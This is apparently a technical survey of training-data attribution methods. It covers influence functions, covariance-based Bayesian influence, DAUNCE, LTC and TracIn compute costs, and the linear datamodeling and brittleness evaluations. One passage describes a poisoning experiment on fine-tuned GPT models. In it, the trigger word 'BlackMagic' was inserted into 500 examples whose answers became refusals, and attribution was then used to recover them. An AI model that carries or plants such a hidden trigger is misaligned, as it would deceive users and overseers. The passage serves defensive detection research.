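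Chai and colleagues tested whether GPTfluence, which predicts loss curves accurately, could also find mislabelled data. They flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset, then inspected the examples in order of each one's estimated influence on itself. GPTfluence found the flipped labels about as fast as random inspection and slightly slower than TracInCP. They do report higher accuracy after correcting the examples that GPTfluence ranked first.

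Simfluence's regression also misses some interactions between training examples. Guu and colleagues illustrate this with one example that teaches a model that Paris is in France and another that France is in Europe. Together, the two might teach the model that Paris is in Europe, although neither would do so alone.

### Why a covariance can measure influence

Another approach replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over parameters. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and write Lᵢ for its loss. Now draw parameters with probability

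p(θ) ∝ exp(−S(θ)), where S(θ) = Σ wᵢLᵢ(θ)

Parameters with a low total loss are the most likely. This is a *Gibbs distribution*, and if the losses are negative log-probabilities, it is also a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. The expected loss on a held-out example q is

E[L_q] = ∫ L_q e^(−S) dθ / ∫ e^(−S) dθ

The effect of giving example i slightly more weight is the derivative of this fraction with respect to wᵢ:

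1. Raising wᵢ changes e^(−S) at the rate −Lᵢe^(−S).
2. The change in the numerator therefore contributes −E[LᵢL_q].
3. The change in the denominator contributes +E[Lᵢ] · E[L_q].

Adding the two contributions gives

dE[L_q]/dwᵢ = −(E[LᵢL_q] − E[Lᵢ] · E[L_q]) = −Cov(Lᵢ, L_q)

A positive covariance thus means that extra weight on example i lowers the expected held-out loss. For example, suppose there are only two possible networks and they are equally likely. The first has a loss of 1 on a training ship and 0.4 on a held-out ship, and the second has losses of 2 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding 0.1 to the training ship's weight raises the probability of the first network to about 52.5%. The expected held-out loss falls from 0.500 to 0.495, which matches the formula.

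*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies the same idea to reward models (models that score other models' answers), calls this the static fluctuation–response relation, a standard result in physics. The relation justifies reading a covariance causally because the way the distribution already fluctuates determines how it responds to a small change in the data.

The identity also works for an example outside the training set, whose weight is zero. The covariance between two held-out ships gives the effect of starting to train on one of them. This is a causal prediction, but it doesn't mean that either ship contributed to the existing network.

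### The Gaussian case

Suppose the average training loss is a quadratic bowl around θ*, with Hessian H. The total loss then has Hessian nH, and the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centred at θ* with covariance matrix (nH)⁻¹. The parameters spread widely in flat directions and little in steep ones. If the two losses are nearly linear across this region, they differ from their values at θ* by g(z) · (θ − θ*) and g(q) · (θ − θ*), which gives

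Cov(L_z, L_q) = (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

This is exactly the influence function's estimate of the leave-one-out effect. The sampled losses supply the inverse Hessian without anyone having to compute it.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also derives the corrections for curvature in the individual losses. These corrections shrink faster than the main term as the training set grows. The Gaussian approximation fails for deep networks, whose Hessians usually aren't invertible, but the covariance identity doesn't depend on that approximation.

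### Why an ordinary training run is a poor substitute

The covariance between two losses depends on how the parameters vary. The table shows how much this matters for photographs F and G, which TracIn and the influence function ranked in opposite orders. It assumes linear losses and uses the same gradients and curvatures as before. The scale of each row is arbitrary, so only the comparison between F and G within each row is meaningful.

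| How the parameters vary | Covariance, F | Covariance, G | Correlation, F | Correlation, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in every direction | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Gibbs distribution: most in flat directions | 0.155 | 0.415 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Training updates: most in steep directions | 1.205 | 0.265 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Equal variation in all directions reproduces the gradient inner product, and the Gibbs distribution reproduces the influence function. The last row assumes, as before, that training updates vary in proportion to the curvature, which favours steep directions. Recording more epochs wouldn't correct this bias.

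Correlation has a separate problem, which is that it discards the size of the effect, and that size is needed to answer a causal question. Even under the Gibbs distribution, correlation ranks F above G, although the covariance for G is 2.7 times as large. Correlation divides the covariance by how much each loss varies, and the loss on G varies a lot because it depends on the flat direction.

The parameters in a training run also have no fixed distribution, because they drift from a random start towards a trained network. LTC and CLD remove much of the resulting trend by using loss changes, but these changes measure how the losses respond to updates, while the identity concerns the losses at different parameter values. Sampling at fixed settings also avoids shared causes of loss changes, such as learning-rate cuts.

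Using more observations also reduces chance correlations. With 100 independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 0.1, so the highest score among 50,000 unrelated images would be about 0.4 by chance. With 400 observations, the highest score would be about 0.2. A training run has few epochs, and their losses depend on one another, so chance correlations are harder to rule out.

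### Sampling around a trained network

Sampling the full Gibbs distribution of a large network is impractical, so Kreer and colleagues sample near one trained network θ*. They multiply the distribution by exp(−γ‖θ − θ*‖²/2), where a larger γ keeps the samples closer to θ*. In the Gaussian case, this has the same effect as damping an influence function.

The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. Starting from the trained parameters θ*, the program repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ* and adds random noise. At each draw, it records the losses on all the training and held-out examples of interest. The result has the same form as an ordinary loss record, but each column corresponds to a random variation of one network instead of an epoch.

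They tested these *Bayesian influence functions* on ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10, using four chains of 100 draws. They then retrained the network on 100 random subsets of the training data and calculated the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of training on those subsets. The method matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, and both did better than gradient inner products and a single-model version of TRAK. But the scores varied substantially with the random seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effects of individual examples.

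The results on language were worse. For Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method's best LDS from a wide search over sampling settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient inner products. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap, but this is unproven, since the usual convergence guarantees for Langevin sampling may not hold for neural networks.

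Two sampler settings, γ and the weight of the training loss relative to the noise, also change what the method estimates. In the Gaussian case, the values used for CIFAR-10 are equivalent to a damping of 50 on the curvature of the average loss, whereas the EK-FAC comparison used 10⁻⁸. At a damping of 50, directions with curvature far below 50 get almost equal weight, as in a gradient inner product. The two methods can therefore agree on a benchmark while estimating different quantities.

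The Bayesian score and EK-FAC sometimes even give a training example's influence opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, photographs of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian score but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right. Oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges, and the Bayesian score, with the sampling settings they used, may have captured only the broader effect.

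### Covariance without provenance

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same covariance to map which inputs a network treats alike. They first tested it on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The two tasks used different input symbols to encourage the network to handle them separately. If two tasks depend on separate parameters, changing one task's parameters shouldn't affect the other's losses. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were indeed concentrated around zero, while those within each task were much larger.

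They then used 10,000 validation images to study Inception-v1, a network trained on ImageNet. The correlations broadly followed the categories of WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, with animals separate from objects and dogs in their own region. Some of the closest matches, such as a fluffy coat and fluffy animals, shared only a texture.

The network had not trained on any of these validation images, so the correlations can't show where its abilities came from. Adam and colleagues distinguish this "functional coupling" from provenance, meaning which training examples were responsible for a behaviour. CLD scores can also reflect functional coupling, but no equivalent identity converts a CLD score into the effect of a specified change.

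### Perturbing the training data

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) produces the variation by training on altered data. It continues training a trained network on a random 30% of the training set, with an added term that pushes the parameters randomly along or against each example's gradient. It repeats this to get 200 networks, then scores each pair of examples by the covariance or correlation of their losses across the networks.

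The theoretical argument resembles the Gaussian case. Each perturbed network's parameters shift by H⁻¹ times a randomly weighted average of the training gradients. Across many networks, the covariance matrix of these shifts is proportional to

(1/n) · H⁻¹ F H⁻¹

where F is the average of g gᵀ over the training examples. If F equals H, this simplifies to H⁻¹/n, and the covariance of the losses becomes the influence function. The two matrices are equal on average if the model's probabilities are correct. They can differ a lot for a network that has memorised its training labels, because its gradients on the training examples are then close to zero. The argument also leaves out the random choice of subsets.

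On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, DAUNCE had an LDS of 0.130 with correlation and 0.124 with covariance, so discarding the size of the effect didn't lower the score in this test. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers with very large gradients, which can dominate a covariance. These figures aren't comparable with the Pythia results because Pan and colleagues rank the retrained networks separately for each query, while the formula in the Bayesian influence paper ranks the queries within each retrained network. Ranking the queries can reward a method for predicting which ones are hard.

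DAUNCE can get close to its maximum LDS with fewer networks than its default of 200. Pan and colleagues fitted the curve 0.16 × (1 − e^(−0.085K)) to the LDS for K networks. The curve reaches half its ceiling with about eight networks and over 90% of it with 30. But the ceiling is only 0.16, so training more networks wouldn't make the predictions accurate.

The method can also work without access to a model's parameters. Pan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. In 500 of these, they inserted the word "BlackMagic" and replaced the answer with a refusal. They then fine-tuned 50 further versions on random sets of 512 examples and compared the losses, which they calculated from the probabilities the service returned. For sampled queries that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included altered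 ones. The altered examples were easy to find, since they made up a tenth of the data and shared a rare word that a text search would have found.

### The distribution that matters

All these scores depend on the distribution that produces the networks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tested this on Pythia-14M with *susceptibilities*, which use covariances to measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data. It replaced the Gibbs distribution with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. A clustering algorithm then found 288 groups of text instead of 510, and a single pattern accounted for 87% of the variation instead of 71%. The paper concludes that the noise-based scores are "in many ways inferior". Adding random noise to a network's parameters is therefore not enough, even though the losses would still vary together.

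Kreer and colleagues point out that their method can score any checkpoint, so researchers can follow an example's influence through training. But the distribution changes with each checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses these scores at successive checkpoints to compare original training examples with rewritten versions. Because it doesn't treat absolute scores from different checkpoints as comparable, it compares each pair within a checkpoint and then checks whether the difference persists across checkpoints. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariance to detect anomalies.

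The relevant distribution for predicting the effect of retraining is the one that retraining would produce. Because training is random, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as how removing it changes the distribution of results over many runs. An example might leave the average loss on a query unchanged but make that loss vary more from run to run. The covariance identity gives only the change in the average, but the same sampled losses can also give the change in the variance, −Cov(Lᵢ, (L_q − E[L_q])²).

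Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that even with a fixed random seed, removing a few examples can shift the contents of later batches, and small differences can grow until training ends in a quite different region of parameter space. Influence functions estimate a small shift around the current network, so they may be better at predicting how a collection of runs would change than how one particular run would.

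Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a link between influence functions and stochastic gradient descent that doesn't require a convex loss. If the learning rate shrinks suitably, training settles at a minimum, and further technical conditions hold, the effect of reweighting an example throughout the run approaches the influence function plus a remainder in directions where the loss is flat. The remainder can depend on the path training took. The result also describes a limit, while real runs stop after a finite number of steps.

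The Bayesian method instead assumes that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are distributed roughly like samples from the Gibbs distribution. Feldman and Zhang don't need this assumption because they sample networks by actually retraining on random subsets of the data, which takes much more compute.

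## Computing and storage costs compared

TracIn takes about 77 times as much extra computation as LTC on ImageNet, according to the formulas in the LTC paper. That ratio depends on how many checkpoints TracIn uses, where the training losses come from, and whether the computation for the training run is counted. Under some reasonable choices, LTC takes more computation than TracIn.

### The published formulas

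Nagaraj and colleagues compare methods by their *overhead*, meaning the computation and storage they need beyond one ordinary training run. Their formulas use these symbols:

- N is the number of training examples and Q the number of held-out examples.
- T is the number of epochs.
- f is the number of operations in a forward pass on one example. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 2f, so a gradient costs 3f in total.
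- p is the number of parameters in the model, and p′ is the smaller number of dimensions left after compressing a gradient.
- R is the number of models trained, and α is the fraction of the data used to train each one.

| Method | Operations | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| LTC | QTf | NT |
| TracIn | 3NTf | NTp |
| TRAK | 2NRpp′ | Np′ |
| Arnoldi influence functions | 2NQpp′ | NQp |
| Datamodels | 3αNRTf | RN |

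LTC needs a forward pass on each held-out example after every epoch, and it stores one loss per training example per epoch. TracIn computes a gradient for every training example at every epoch. *Arnoldi influence functions* approximate the Hessian using only its directions of strongest curvature, and keep only each gradient's components along those directions. *Datamodels* are regressions that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training set, so fitting them requires training many models on random subsets of the data.

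In the paper's ImageNet case, N is 1,281,167, Q is 50,000 and T is 90. The model is ResNet-18, with about 11.7 million parameters and an f of about 1.8 billion. LTC's overhead is therefore

50,000 × 90 × 1.8 billion ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

or about 8 petaFLOPs, where a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. The loss record holds 115 million numbers, which take up 0.46 GB at four bytes each. The same substitution for TracIn gives 629 petaFLOPs and 5.4 million GB.

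### Saving checkpoints instead of gradients

The formula's 5.4 million GB is the space needed to store a full gradient for every image at every epoch. TracIn doesn't need to store these gradients, because a program can recompute each one from model parameters saved after each epoch and discard it after taking the inner product. Ninety checkpoints of ResNet-18 take up 4.2 GB, less than a millionth of that space.

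The 629 petaFLOPs are a fair estimate for all 90 checkpoints, but TracIn's practical version is designed to use only a few. With ten checkpoints, the training gradients take about 70 petaFLOPs and the held-out gradients another 3.

These figures assume that a program can compute a separate gradient for each example as efficiently as it computes a batch's average gradient. Simple code processes one example at a time, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so it can take many times longer than the operation count suggests.

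### Whether the training losses are free

The figure of 8 petaFLOPs for LTC counts only the held-out images, so it is correct if the training losses are logged during training. The published algorithm re-evaluates every training image after each epoch, which takes another NTf operations, or about 210 petaFLOPs.

The table compares the choices for ImageNet. The TracIn figures include held-out gradients, and the percentages are relative to the training run's 629 petaFLOPs.

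| Method | Extra petaFLOPs | Share of training | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, logged losses | 8 | 1% | 0.5 GB |
| LTC, re-evaluated every epoch | 218 | 35% | 0.5 GB |
| LTC, re-evaluated every third epoch | 73 | 12% | 0.2 GB |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 73 | 12% | 0.5 GB |
| TracIn, 90 checkpoints | 653 | 104% | 4.2 GB |

A gradient takes three times as much computation as a loss, so re-evaluating losses at 30 checkpoints takes exactly as much computation as TracIn at ten. Logging losses during training saves a large amount of computation but produces noisier loss changes. Keeping the cleaner losses of a fixed checkpoint while reducing computation requires using fewer checkpoints or scoring only some of the images.

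### Scoring many queries

A loss record saves more computation when there are many separate queries. Once the record exists, correlating every ImageNet training image with all 50,000 held-out images takes less than 0.01 petaFLOPs, because each trajectory has only 90 numbers. Taking full gradient inner products for the same pairs at ten checkpoints would take about 7,500 petaFLOPs, because each gradient has 11.7 million entries. The table's formula for TracIn omits the computation for these inner products, which is negligible when each training image needs only one overall score. In that case, the program can average the held-out gradients first and then take one inner product per training image at each checkpoint.

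Scoring a query from losses also takes little compute when the query arrives after training, if the checkpoints still exist. The program runs the new photograph through each checkpoint and correlates the resulting loss trajectory with the stored record. TracIn has to recompute the training gradients, which takes 70 petaFLOPs, unless someone has stored them in compressed form. At 512 numbers per gradient, the gradients from ten checkpoints would take up about 26 GB, which is over 50 times the size of the loss record but fits easily on an ordinary disk.

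### Problems with the other formulas

The Arnoldi formula counts a separate gradient compression for every pair of training and held-out examples. A program can compress each gradient once and reuse it for every pair, so the correct number of compressions is N + Q instead of NQ. In the ImageNet case, N + Q is about 48,000 times smaller. The storage formula has the same problem and gives about 3 billion GB.

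For TRAK, by contrast, the formula underestimates the computation. Nagaraj and colleagues include the training of R − 1 additional models in their derivation, then drop it as small compared with compressing the gradients. But with ten ResNet-18 models, each trained on half of ImageNet, the additional training takes about 2,800 petaFLOPs, more than twice the roughly 1,200 their formula gives for compressing every gradient to 4,096 dimensions.

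Datamodels take a lot of compute. Training one model on half of ImageNet takes about 314 petaFLOPs, so training even 100 would take about 31,000 petaFLOPs. A regression with over a million unknowns would probably need far more than 100 models.

### Including the training run

None of these overheads includes the first training run. Leaving it out makes sense if the model was going to be trained anyway and the aim is to study it. But choosing data before training a large model requires training a proxy model first, and Nagaraj and colleagues include that computation for CLD.

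In their example, they use ResNet-18 as the proxy, select 10% of ImageNet and train the larger ResNet-50 on that subset. They hold out 12,812 images and train both networks for 90 epochs.

| Step | PetaFLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training the proxy on all the training data | 622.7 |
| Held-out losses | 2.1 |
| Training ResNet-50 on the selected 10% | 280.1 |
| Total | 904.8 |

The held-out losses, LTC's only published overhead, account for 0.2% of this total. Re-evaluating the training losses would add 208 petaFLOPs. The same paper gives a total of 1,525 petaFLOPs for TDDS, a selection method that computes every example's gradient after every proxy epoch. On this accounting, TDDS uses 1.7 times as much compute as CLD. Stopping the proxy after 45 epochs, which hardly changed the accuracy of the selected subsets, would reduce CLD's total to about 592 petaFLOPs.

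The figures for the two networks seem to use different units. The paper's f for ResNet-18 matches the usual count of *multiply–adds*, in which a multiplication and the addition after it count as one operation. Its f for ResNet-50, 8.2 billion, is twice the usual multiply–add count. As published, training ResNet-50 on all the data would take about 2,800 petaFLOPs, so CLD appears to save 68%. If both networks are measured in multiply–adds, the total is about 1,400 for training on all the data and 765 for CLD, a saving of 45%. The comparisons between LTC and TracIn use only ResNet-18, so the difference in units doesn't affect them.

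### Gradient inner products during training

Gradient methods also need much less computation than they used to, mainly because they reuse computations that training already does. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which is based on the *Shapley value*. This rule from game theory credits each player with the average amount they add across all the groups they could join. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and the amount divided among them is the change in held-out loss caused by one training step. An example's score is the sum of its credits over the run.

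Computing each example's share of the credit exactly would mean testing every subset of every batch. With a first-order expansion, each example's effect is independent of the others, and its share is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient and the held-out example's gradient. This is the TracIn calculation, applied at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. A second-order version adds a curvature term, so that copies of the same example in a batch share the credit. On GPT-2, the relative error in the predicted loss change was generally under 10% for the first-order version and under 4% for the second-order one.

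The saving comes from a method that Wang and colleagues call the *ghost dot-product*. It relies on the same property of a layer's gradient as EK-FAC: for example z, the gradient of the weights is the product of two lists, the layer's input a(z) and the gradient at its output δ(z). The inner product of two such gradients simplifies to

[a(z) · a(q)] × [δ(z) · δ(q)]

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a sum of a million products with two sums of 1,000 products each. The backward pass already computes a and δ for every example, so the program only has to add the held-out example to the batch and doesn't have to build the separate gradients. For text, the calculation has to cover every pair of positions in the two sequences, so it saves less.

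When Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-small on the Pile, a large collection of text, the first-order version ran at close to normal training speed and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

The main restriction is that someone has to choose the held-out data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. Each step also has to process all the held-out examples again, because their gradients change with the parameters. A few dozen examples are manageable, but a set of 50,000 would be nearly 200 times the size of a batch of 256.

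The first-order formula also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which carries over part of its earlier steps and rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values under both optimisers by retraining on random subsets, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. They report two different figures, 0.11 and 0.74, for the correlation between the standard formula's scores and actual contributions under Adam. Their corrected version reaches over 0.99. It processed 87.85 examples a second, about 95% of normal training speed, compared with 25.58 for a version that computed separate gradients.

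A loss record doesn't need such a correction, because the recorded losses already reflect the optimiser's updates. But it doesn't show how much each example contributed to those updates.

### Compressed gradients for language models

Storing compressed gradients removes the need to choose queries in advance. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe et al., 2025) introduced LoGra, a compression method for influence functions on large language models, and LogIX, a software package. On Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion-token dataset, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than more computationally intensive influence methods and used up to five times less GPU memory, with competitive accuracy.

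These tools usually make one or two extra passes over the training data. Nautival's Traceprop avoids them by working during training. In each tracked layer, it takes the two lists that the ghost dot-product uses and compresses each with a small random matrix before multiplying them, so it never computes the full gradient. It also uses the compressed lists to estimate curvature, which would otherwise need a separate pass.

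Nautival measured the added training time on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, while fine-tuning two Pythia models.

| | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| LogIX, during training | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| LogIX, default two-pass setting | 147.9% | Not measured |

The smaller model's 2.6% overhead is far below the 35% that re-evaluating every ImageNet loss adds to training, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Pythia runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers, so the gradients were much smaller than in full training. Each run also lasted only 200 steps. The overhead grew with model size for reasons that Nautival could not identify, and the full method remains untested on several GPUs at once.

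Traceprop also isn't suitable for networks with *batch normalisation*, which adjusts each example's values using the other examples in the batch. Each example's loss then depends on the whole batch, so its gradient can't be cleanly separated from the others. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, so logging losses is still simpler for the image classifiers in the LTC and CLD experiments.

### Text that a model sees only once

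Image classifiers train on each photograph many times, so recording its losses takes little extra computation. In language-model pretraining, most text appears about once, so logging gives only one loss per passage, and computing a loss change requires at least two.

The alternative is to run the text through saved checkpoints. Training on a passage once takes 3f of compute and each re-evaluation takes f, so computing 30 losses for every passage would take ten times as much compute as the whole training run. For an image classifier that trains for 90 epochs, re-evaluating the training set 30 times adds only about 11%. For a language model, scoring a random 1% of the text at 30 checkpoints would take 10% of the training compute, which is practical for studying the data but doesn't give a score for every passage.

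TracIn at ten checkpoints would also take ten times as much compute as training. Methods that collect gradients during training avoid this extra computation because they use an example's gradient only once, at the step that trains on it.

If the program trains on a passage only once, that step falls in just one interval between checkpoints. The loss changes in the other intervals come from training on other text, apart from any lasting effect of that step. A high correlation with held-out data would therefore be even weaker evidence that the passage itself helped.

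Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, which gives too few loss changes for a stable correlation unless someone evaluates the data more often. Nagaraj and colleagues list fine-tuning from a pretrained checkpoint among the cases where CLD may not be feasible, because the earlier trajectory is missing.

### What each method needs

The table assumes that one trained model already exists or that its training run is about to start. "Saved weights" means parameters that must be stored to compute the scores.

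| Method | Losses | Saved weights | Gradients | Curvature | Additional training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC and CLD | Training and held-out, at many checkpoints | Only for later queries or re-evaluation | None | None | None, or one proxy run |
| TracIn | None | Several checkpoints | Training and held-out, at each checkpoint | None | None |
| In-Run Data Shapley | None | None | Inner products at every step, with held-out data chosen in advance | Second-order version only | None |
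| Traceprop | None | Final model, for query gradients | Compressed, during training | Approximate, during training | None |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | None | Final model | Training and held-out | Approximate, after training | None |
| TRAK | None | Final weights of each model | Compressed, after training | From the compressed gradients | Usually several |
| Datamodels | Outputs on each query | None once the outputs are recorded | None | None | Hundreds or more |
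| Leave-one-out retraining | Final loss on each query | None once the losses are recorded | None | None | One per training example, before repeats |

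## How well the scores predict the effect of retraining

Attribution scores are meant to predict what would happen if someone trained the model on different data. Nagaraj and colleagues tested their loss-based score by training networks on random subsets of the data and checking whether the score predicted the results. They also removed the highest-ranked images and counted how many predictions changed.

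### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method ranks training subsets by their effect on a query. *TRAK* introduced it because other checks have drawbacks. Judging the top-ranked images by eye is subjective, and measuring leave-one-out effects takes too much compute for large models. Success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled images, may depend on the details of that task.

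To calculate the LDS, a researcher draws random subsets of equal size, trains a model on each, and records an output for the query, such as the probability of the correct class. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, usually averaged over many queries.

Suppose there are six training images, and their scores for a held-out image of a ship are A = 0.8, B = 0.5, C = 0.3, D = 0.1, E = −0.2 and F = −0.4. The table shows five subsets of three images each.

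| Subset | Sum of scores | Probability of "ship" after training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 1.4 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 0.7 | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, E | 0.6 | 0.77 | 3 | 2 |
| A, E, F | 0.2 | 0.58 | 4 | 5 |
| C, D, F | 0.0 | 0.62 | 5 | 4 |

Four subsets are ranked one place too high or too low, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. For n subsets without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

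Multiplying every score by ten, or adding 0.5 to every score, would leave the LDS unchanged. Each subset has three images, so adding 0.5 would raise every sum by 1.5. It would also make all six scores positive. The LDS therefore can't be used to test whether an image with a negative score does harm, which is how the LTC paper interprets negative scores.

The LDS has a simple meaning in an idealised case where each training example has a fixed effect on the query, the effects add up, and retraining has no randomness. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* proves that the Pearson correlation across random subsets then equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects across all the training examples. An LDS of 0.25 would mean, roughly, that the scores account for 6% of the variance in the true effects. Subset size makes no difference in this case, so if a method's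 LDS changes with subset size, the cause is either noise or effects that don't simply add up.

### The comparison with gradient methods

Nagaraj and colleagues calculated the LDS for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, using 200 randomly chosen queries. They varied the *sampling ratio*, the share of the training set in each subset, from 0.3 up to a ratio that leaves out only one image. For each ratio, they trained ten networks on each of 100 subsets, a total of 1,000 training runs.

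They compared LTC with TracIn, TRAK and Arnoldi influence functions, and trained ten models to compute each method's scores. They also included precomputed scores from datamodels and from Feldman and Zhang's method, which compares models trained with and without an example. Datamodels have an advantage on this test because they are regressions fitted to the outputs of models trained on random subsets. *TRAK* treats them as an "oracle" for this reason.

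LTC had lower LDS values than TracIn and TRAK at low sampling ratios, and the gap narrowed as the subsets grew. When the subsets left out only one image, the LDS values dropped, which Nagaraj and colleagues attribute to the randomness of retraining. They report the results only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. They conclude that LTC measures something different from the other methods but follows the same trends at higher ratios.

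The CLD paper reports the same comparison with the same settings and conclusions. Nagaraj and colleagues used the single-query form of CLD there, which is identical to pairwise LTC, so their result isn't a second test of the idea.

Nagaraj and colleagues probably made the comparison noisier by recording accuracy on each query, because the average over ten networks can take only 11 values. If a network classifies an easy image of a ship correctly 95% of the time, all ten will get it right for about 60% of the subsets, and those subsets will tie. The loss on the query, or the probability of the correct class, would still differ between them.

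### How retraining noise limits the result

Large subsets share most of their images, so the data causes smaller differences between the networks trained on them, and chance causes a larger share. This lowers every method's LDS and shrinks the differences between methods, so the gap could narrow as subsets grow even if LTC doesn't get better.

If the effects of individual images add up, the variance caused by the choice of subset is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the sampling ratio. The table shows how this would change three scores. It assumes that, at a ratio of 0.5, the choice of subset causes 80% of the variance in the ten-network averages and chance causes the other 20%. It also assumes that the noise and the effect of each image are the same at every ratio, although both are probably larger when the training set is small.

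| Sampling ratio | Perfect score | Score with a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects | Score with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| All but one of 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The second score's LDS is twice the third's in every row, but the difference between them falls from about 0.22 to less than 0.01. Comparing methods by the ratio of their LDS values would avoid this problem, at least until both values are close to zero.

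In the last row, even a perfect score looks useless, because leaving out a single image produces 12,500 times less variance than leaving out a random half of the data. To make up for this, Nagaraj and colleagues would have needed 12,500 times as many networks per subset, or 125,000 instead of ten. Their result for leaving out one image is therefore almost no evidence about how well any of the methods work, including LTC.

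The limited number of subsets adds a smaller error. With 100 subsets, the rank correlation for one query has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over 200 queries reduces this error, but by less than averaging over 200 independent experiments would, because every query uses the same retrained networks.

### Prediction brittleness

*Prediction brittleness* is a more direct test. A researcher removes the k highest-ranked training examples, retrains the model and counts how many queries it now assigns to a different class. Removing many influential examples together can have a large effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of removing one.

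Nagaraj and colleagues used the same 200-query set-up and retrained five times for each set of removed images. Removing the top 800 images, 1.6% of the training set, flipped over half the predictions. LTC's effect was comparable to TracIn's and TRAK's, while datamodels and the method of Feldman and Zhang flipped more predictions.

The papers don't make clear whether each query had its own list of 800 images or all the queries shared one. A shared list is hard to believe. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ResNet-9 classified about 90% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. If removing the same 800 images flipped half the predictions on a typical set of queries, accuracy on that set would fall to 60% at most, even with 49,200 training images left.

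Separate lists are much more plausible, but they change what the result means. The images ranked highest for a ship are probably mostly other ships. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training ships, so removing 800 would take away 16% of the class, specifically the ships whose losses move most like the query's. The flips would show that the network relies on these images to classify that particular ship, but not that the images matter for generalisation as a whole, which is what Nagaraj and colleagues conclude.

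### Whether simpler rankings would do as well

The papers describe no brittleness test with randomly chosen images or with images chosen only for their similarity to the query. Such controls would help explain the flips.

| Images removed | What a similar number of flips would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | Retraining alone changes the predictions |
| 800 random images | The network is sensitive to any loss of data |
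| 800 random images from the query's class | The network is less likely to predict a class with fewer examples |
| The 800 images in the query's class that look most like it | Visual similarity is enough to find the important images |

The first two would probably cause few flips, mostly on queries that are already difficult for the network. The last could well cause about as many as LTC. A network has to learn to recognise an unusual ship from similar ships, and similar ships also tend to have similar loss trajectories, so the two lists may overlap heavily. If so, LTC would still find important images, but so would a similarity search using the trained network, which needs no loss record.

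The LDS comparison also needs a simple baseline that gives every ship a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 2,500 ships, with a standard deviation of 34. Networks trained on subsets with more ships are probably slightly better at recognising ships, so this baseline might have a positive LDS. LTC has to beat the baseline to show that it can distinguish one ship from another.

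Methods that rely on similarity alone seem to do badly on the LDS. *TRAK* tested one that compares the network's internal representations of two images and found that its scores didn't meaningfully predict the effect of retraining, although such methods often produce convincing lists of images. A method could fail this test and still do well on brittleness, because the LDS depends on the scores of all 50,000 images, while brittleness depends only on the top few hundred.

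### Adding up correlations

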